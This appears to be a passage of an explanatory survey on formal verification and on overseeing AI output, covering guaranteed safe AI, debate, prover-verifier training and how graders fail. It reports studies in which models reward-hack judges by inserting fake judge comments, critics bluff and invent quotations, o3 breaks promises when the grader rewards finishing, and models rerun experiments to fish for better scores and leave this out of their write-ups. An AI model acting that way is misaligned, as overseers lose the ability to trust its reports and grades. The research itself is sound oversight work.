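The fuzzing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because the part without proofs had no memory errors either. Lean's design prevents most memory errors in any program, and Claude credited that design with much of the result.

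A sceptic can recheck a mathematical proof with a kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime. But someone who uses lean-zip depends on the runtime every time the program opens a file, even if a second kernel has checked the program's proofs.

A specification can also be used for testing. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent work out properties that code should have and then test them on many inputs. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. Tests like these can't rule out further bugs, but they run the real program, so nobody has to trust that a Lean copy matches it.

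### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use the same approach to control AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't give enough assurance about powerful systems. They point out that people tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They propose a system with three parts:

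- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the roads, the weather, other vehicles and people's behavior. The specification would include traffic rules and limits on the risk of collision. While the car drives, a monitor would check that the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a simpler backup system if they don't.

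As with proof-carrying code, nobody would have to understand the AI system or the proof. But the conclusion applies to the real world only if the world model is right, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

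> (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Guarantees are therefore much easier to get over short periods.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifying harm is difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could specify something easier to measure, but a capable AI system might satisfy the measure and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower tasks, such as building DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

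### Objections and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, quotes a critic who argues that proofs can cover only simplified and uncertain models of the world. For example, before the Perseverance lander went to Mars, engineers proved that the design of its software was free of certain errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

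A model can be imprecise and still support a guarantee. For example, it may give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, without predicting the exact value. If the real temperature always stays within the model's limits, a proof that the system is safe throughout that range also holds for the real system. Researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*.

It is hard to set limits that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. A model that allows any temperature is sound, but nobody could use it to prove that a machine won't overheat. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and adds that anyone who had a guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. The second point is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect when the model is failing.

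The two sides also disagree about how to check DNA for harm. The critic argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body. The reply proposes replacing "harmful" with a narrower test of whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. This is much easier to specify, though the co-author admits that it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would also miss DNA that encodes a bacterial toxin, since a toxin can cause harm without a virus.

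People are even harder to model. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The co-author had already conceded that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on how particular people behave, and recommends it for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

For AI systems that might manipulate people, the co-author suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits. Most useful tasks, including writing a program, have a vast number of acceptable answers, so this protection would apply to few of them.

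Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some of these limits are fundamental. One result is that even simplified forms of a task he calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. But a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, so this result is a weaker objection to a scheme in which an AI system searches for a solution and a small program checks it.

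Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is more moderate in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. He also helped test the Python packages with Claude.

### The programmes in late 2026

The British research agency ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched, with £59 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current director, Ammann, says the original 2024 plan was to demonstrate AI systems doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

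The programme has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its work on specialized AI models because general models were likely to gain the same abilities. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme later cancelled a planned second phase of applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus, but let existing projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

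ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly, and Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. Neither reason is an admission that the critics were right. But the change moves the programme towards software, where the program is itself a precise object and the case for proof is strongest. Ammann cites an earlier American military project in which verified software, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter.

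Private investors have also put $70m of seed funding into &Truth, a company that aims to prove code safe with AI-built proofs (TrustList, *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*). Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, founded the company with two others in early 2026.

Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Safeguarded AI is therefore funding tools that help people inspect both by showing them counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Its 2026 funding call had separate tracks for teams that build verified security software and teams that try to break it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

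## Overseeing AI output that has no formal specification

Formal proofs and verified programs both start from an exact statement of what must be shown, but most of what people want from AI systems can't be stated that way. Nobody can write a theorem whose proof would show that advice is wise or that a design will suit the people who use it. People have to oversee this kind of work by reading it, questioning it and seeing how it turns out, which is more like grading a prose proof than checking a formal proof by machine.

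### What makes kernel checking work

A kernel can judge a proof from an author nobody trusts because four conditions hold:

- The claim is exact, so everyone who checks it is answering the same question.
- The submission contains all the evidence, so nobody has to run an experiment.
- Checking the proof is far easier than finding it.
- Persuasion can't change the verdict.

Other tasks meet fewer of these conditions.

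| Task | Exact claim | All evidence in the submission | Checking far easier than producing | Verdict that persuasion can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Drug candidate | Yes, if researchers fix the trial's goal first | No | No | Mostly, in a blinded trial |
| Research report | In part | In part | Sometimes | No |
| Policy recommendation | Rarely | No | Rarely | No |

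Nobody can tell from a molecule's structure alone whether it will help patients. Someone has to give it to people and wait, which can take years and cost far more than proposing the molecule did. But the result of a good trial is hard to sway with a persuasive argument, because researchers write down in advance which outcome they will measure, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug.

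A reader of a research report can rerun the code and look up the sources, but can't see experiments the author ran but left out. The report may also make claims that nobody can state exactly, such as that a method is an important advance.

A policy recommendation is even harder to check. If a city introduces a congestion charge, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and residents may disagree about which results would be good. Officials usually have to decide based on how strong the argument is.

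Persuasion is the most worrying of these problems when the author is a very capable AI system. People can deal with missing evidence or a slow check by spending more money and time, but an author that can talk the judge into a verdict becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People who hope to hand difficult work to AI systems often say that checking work is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who both work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), disagree about how far this is true. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says Christiano expects AI to go well mostly because people will delegate alignment work to it. Wentworth attributes this expectation to a belief that solutions are generally easy to verify. Several readers objected that the usual claim is only that checking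 is easier than producing, which can be true even when checking is hard.

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the slogan that checking is easier than producing to the theory of computation. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most experts believe that some of them are hard to solve. Wentworth points out that this compares checking with producing only where checking is already easy. In his counterexample, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will.

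One approach is to require the author to supply evidence along with the output. As with proof-carrying code, a customer can ask for a program and a proof that it stops, and send back any proof that is too hard to follow. This doesn't help with a policy, because no document an author could attach would settle whether the policy will work.

A reply to Wentworth, apparently by Christiano, is based on everyday experience instead. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort spent committing it. Wentworth answers that this is true only because reviewers and investigators are allowed to miss things. If overlooking an error carried a death sentence, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. The counterargument is that nobody would feel competent to write one under that threat either, and that delegation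 needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat.

Their most useful exchange is about security. A defender has to search a whole program for a single flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But once someone points out a real flaw, other people can usually confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack, so the reply suggests using AI systems to find the flaws. It includes a request for critics to name a vulnerability that stays hard to recognize after someone has explained it, and reports that laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks in some entries to a contest for deceptive code.

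Wentworth responds that people who can't recognize such a flaw wouldn't notice that they had seen a counterexample. Another commenter points out that a list of confirmed flaws doesn't show that none remain.

Wentworth also imagines receiving a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. This is the misformalization problem again, except that there is no textbook to compare the statement against.

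Checking seems easier than producing for most work that people delegate today, and Wentworth's examples of badly designed household goods do little to refute this. A chair may give its owner a sore neck, but testing a chair is still easier than building one. His stronger argument is that a single property can block delegation if it is hard to check and people's survival depends on it. In that case, whether checking can catch a flaw in that property matters more than whether checking is easier than producing.

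### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AI systems find flaws in each other's answers. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. A judge who couldn't assess a long report might still be able to settle the one point on which the debaters disagree. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

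A dishonest debater can argue for a false claim in so many plausible steps that an honest opponent can't find the faulty one, even knowing there is one. Theorists call this the obfuscated argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a 2025 design, *prover–estimator debate*, with progress on it. In that design, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be right and doesn't have to name the faulty one.

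In early experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and was less reliable when everyone had the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on human judges, about half of whom began with a mistaken belief about the general topic being debated. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. For comparison, a single AI consultant argued for one of the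 statements, and the judge could question it.

| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but a single judge was still unreliable afterwards, since guessing would have scored 50%. Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Only about a quarter of judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate, but 75% of them were right.

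Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Training with a critic

Those debaters had not been trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when models do learn from the judge's verdicts. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on contest-style mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

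In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who saw the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. A third version rewarded the solver for matching the known answers, to estimate the best achievable result.

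| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

By the researchers' calculation, the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge:

> (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

What happened later in training matters more than the gain of two percentage points. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or the critic's words, and by 60% of the way through training nearly every solution contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable for tasks with no known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

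The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will probably end in judge-hacking. They concede that a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff and to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

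Rewards influenced the models much more than instructions did. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because doing so earned more reward. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The reward generally favored correct answers in this case because the judge could often recognize them. A judge of policy advice might not recognize good advice, and training on its rewards could then teach a model to write whatever sounds best.

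### Training a prover to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the model to write output that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed why this might be necessary. When they trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers, its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and became largely unintelligible. As training continued, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

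The researchers then trained two models against each other. The larger one, the *prover*, wrote solutions in one of two roles. Its task in the helpful role was to write correct solutions that the smaller model, the *verifier*, would accept, and in the sneaky role it was to get wrong solutions accepted. For each batch of solutions to a problem, the researchers compared the verifier's scores with the average and set the prover's reward as follows.

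| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | The margin above average | Minus that margin |
| Wrong, above-average score | Minus that margin | The margin above average |
| Any other solution | −1 | −1 |

After each round they trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, including the deceptive ones. Later verifiers were harder to fool. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds could judge its solutions about as well as those of the model before training. But it never became as accurate as the prover trained only for correct answers. They call this loss a "legibility tax".

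The method worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. With a verifier a tenth of that size, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. A convincing style can therefore come from training in either honesty or deceit. The method also needs problems with known answers, because training the prover requires knowing which of its solutions were correct. Developers could train on such problems and hope that the clear style carries over to other work, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't test this on anything like a policy recommendation.

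### How graders fail

Graders of prose proofs make mistakes even though every proof is either right or wrong. On tasks with less clear standards of correctness, models may also learn to optimize for the grader's approval, and people may be easy to persuade.

A model that aims for its grader's approval and one that aims to do the job behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They used documents instead of a prompt because a capable model might recognize a prompt as a test.

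The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

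The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In separate coding tests, later versions tended to side more with the grader's preferences, though the strength of the trend varied. These results show that good behavior under grading can depend on the model's belief that honesty will be rewarded, though they don't show how often a released model with safety training would behave this way. If a model's good behavior does depend on that belief, a spotless record with the grader is weak evidence about what the model will do when nobody is checking, or when the grader is wrong.

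The other weakness is the grader's own judgment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

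The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, against 54 for the human debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The word limits in debate training helped counter a similar weakness in an AI judge.

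In the study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. A careful reviewer with time to check sources should do better than these participants, who weren't experts looking for errors. Most of the persuasive effect faded within five to ten months, but an official may have to decide on a policy the same week.

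Research reports can mislead without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. The target was the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of that gain. Claude Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

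Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. If a method makes no difference and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average exceed the true score by about 1.9 points. A reader who sees only the best run cannot detect this, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

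### What carries over from mathematics

Even when no kernel can check the output, it helps to keep the author out of the check, as proof checking does. A kernel checks a proof without using the author's account of why it works, and a reviewer can come close to this by examining the data, code and logs before reading the report. Epoch's researchers, for example, found the reruns in the models' transcripts. When Kenton and colleagues used fixed outside critics, however, the results were no better than with the judge alone, so a separate critic apparently has to improve along with the solver.

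It also helps to fix the claim before the work begins, as drug trials do. Software company Scale AI does this for AI research in a set of 45 tasks that Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe. Each task has a baseline and a best possible score, and a hidden test measures how much of the gap an AI agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of the problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed

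> (74 − 11) / (100 − 11) ≈ 71%

of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, averaged 29.7%. An agent can't raise this score by describing its method well, and it can't pick its luckiest run if it never sees the hidden results. The price is a narrower question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this criticism of such benchmarks generally, since they leave out research whose success is hard to verify.

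Checkers that fail in different ways are as useful here as they are for kernels. Carro's team also had AI judges discuss each debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from several models, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Forcing a panel of three identical models to agree made it less accurate, so collecting separate verdicts is safer than pressing for consensus.

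People can formalize the parts of a task that allow it. A recommendation to introduce a congestion charge might include a revenue calculation, a traffic forecast, claims about other cities and a judgment about fairness. A proof assistant can check that the revenue program computes the stated formula. Researchers can look up what happened in the other cities, and the city can record the forecast and compare it with traffic a year later. Residents and their representatives still have to judge fairness. The recommendation should state which check covers which part, because a reader who learns that the revenue program has a formal proof may otherwise trust the traffic forecast as well.
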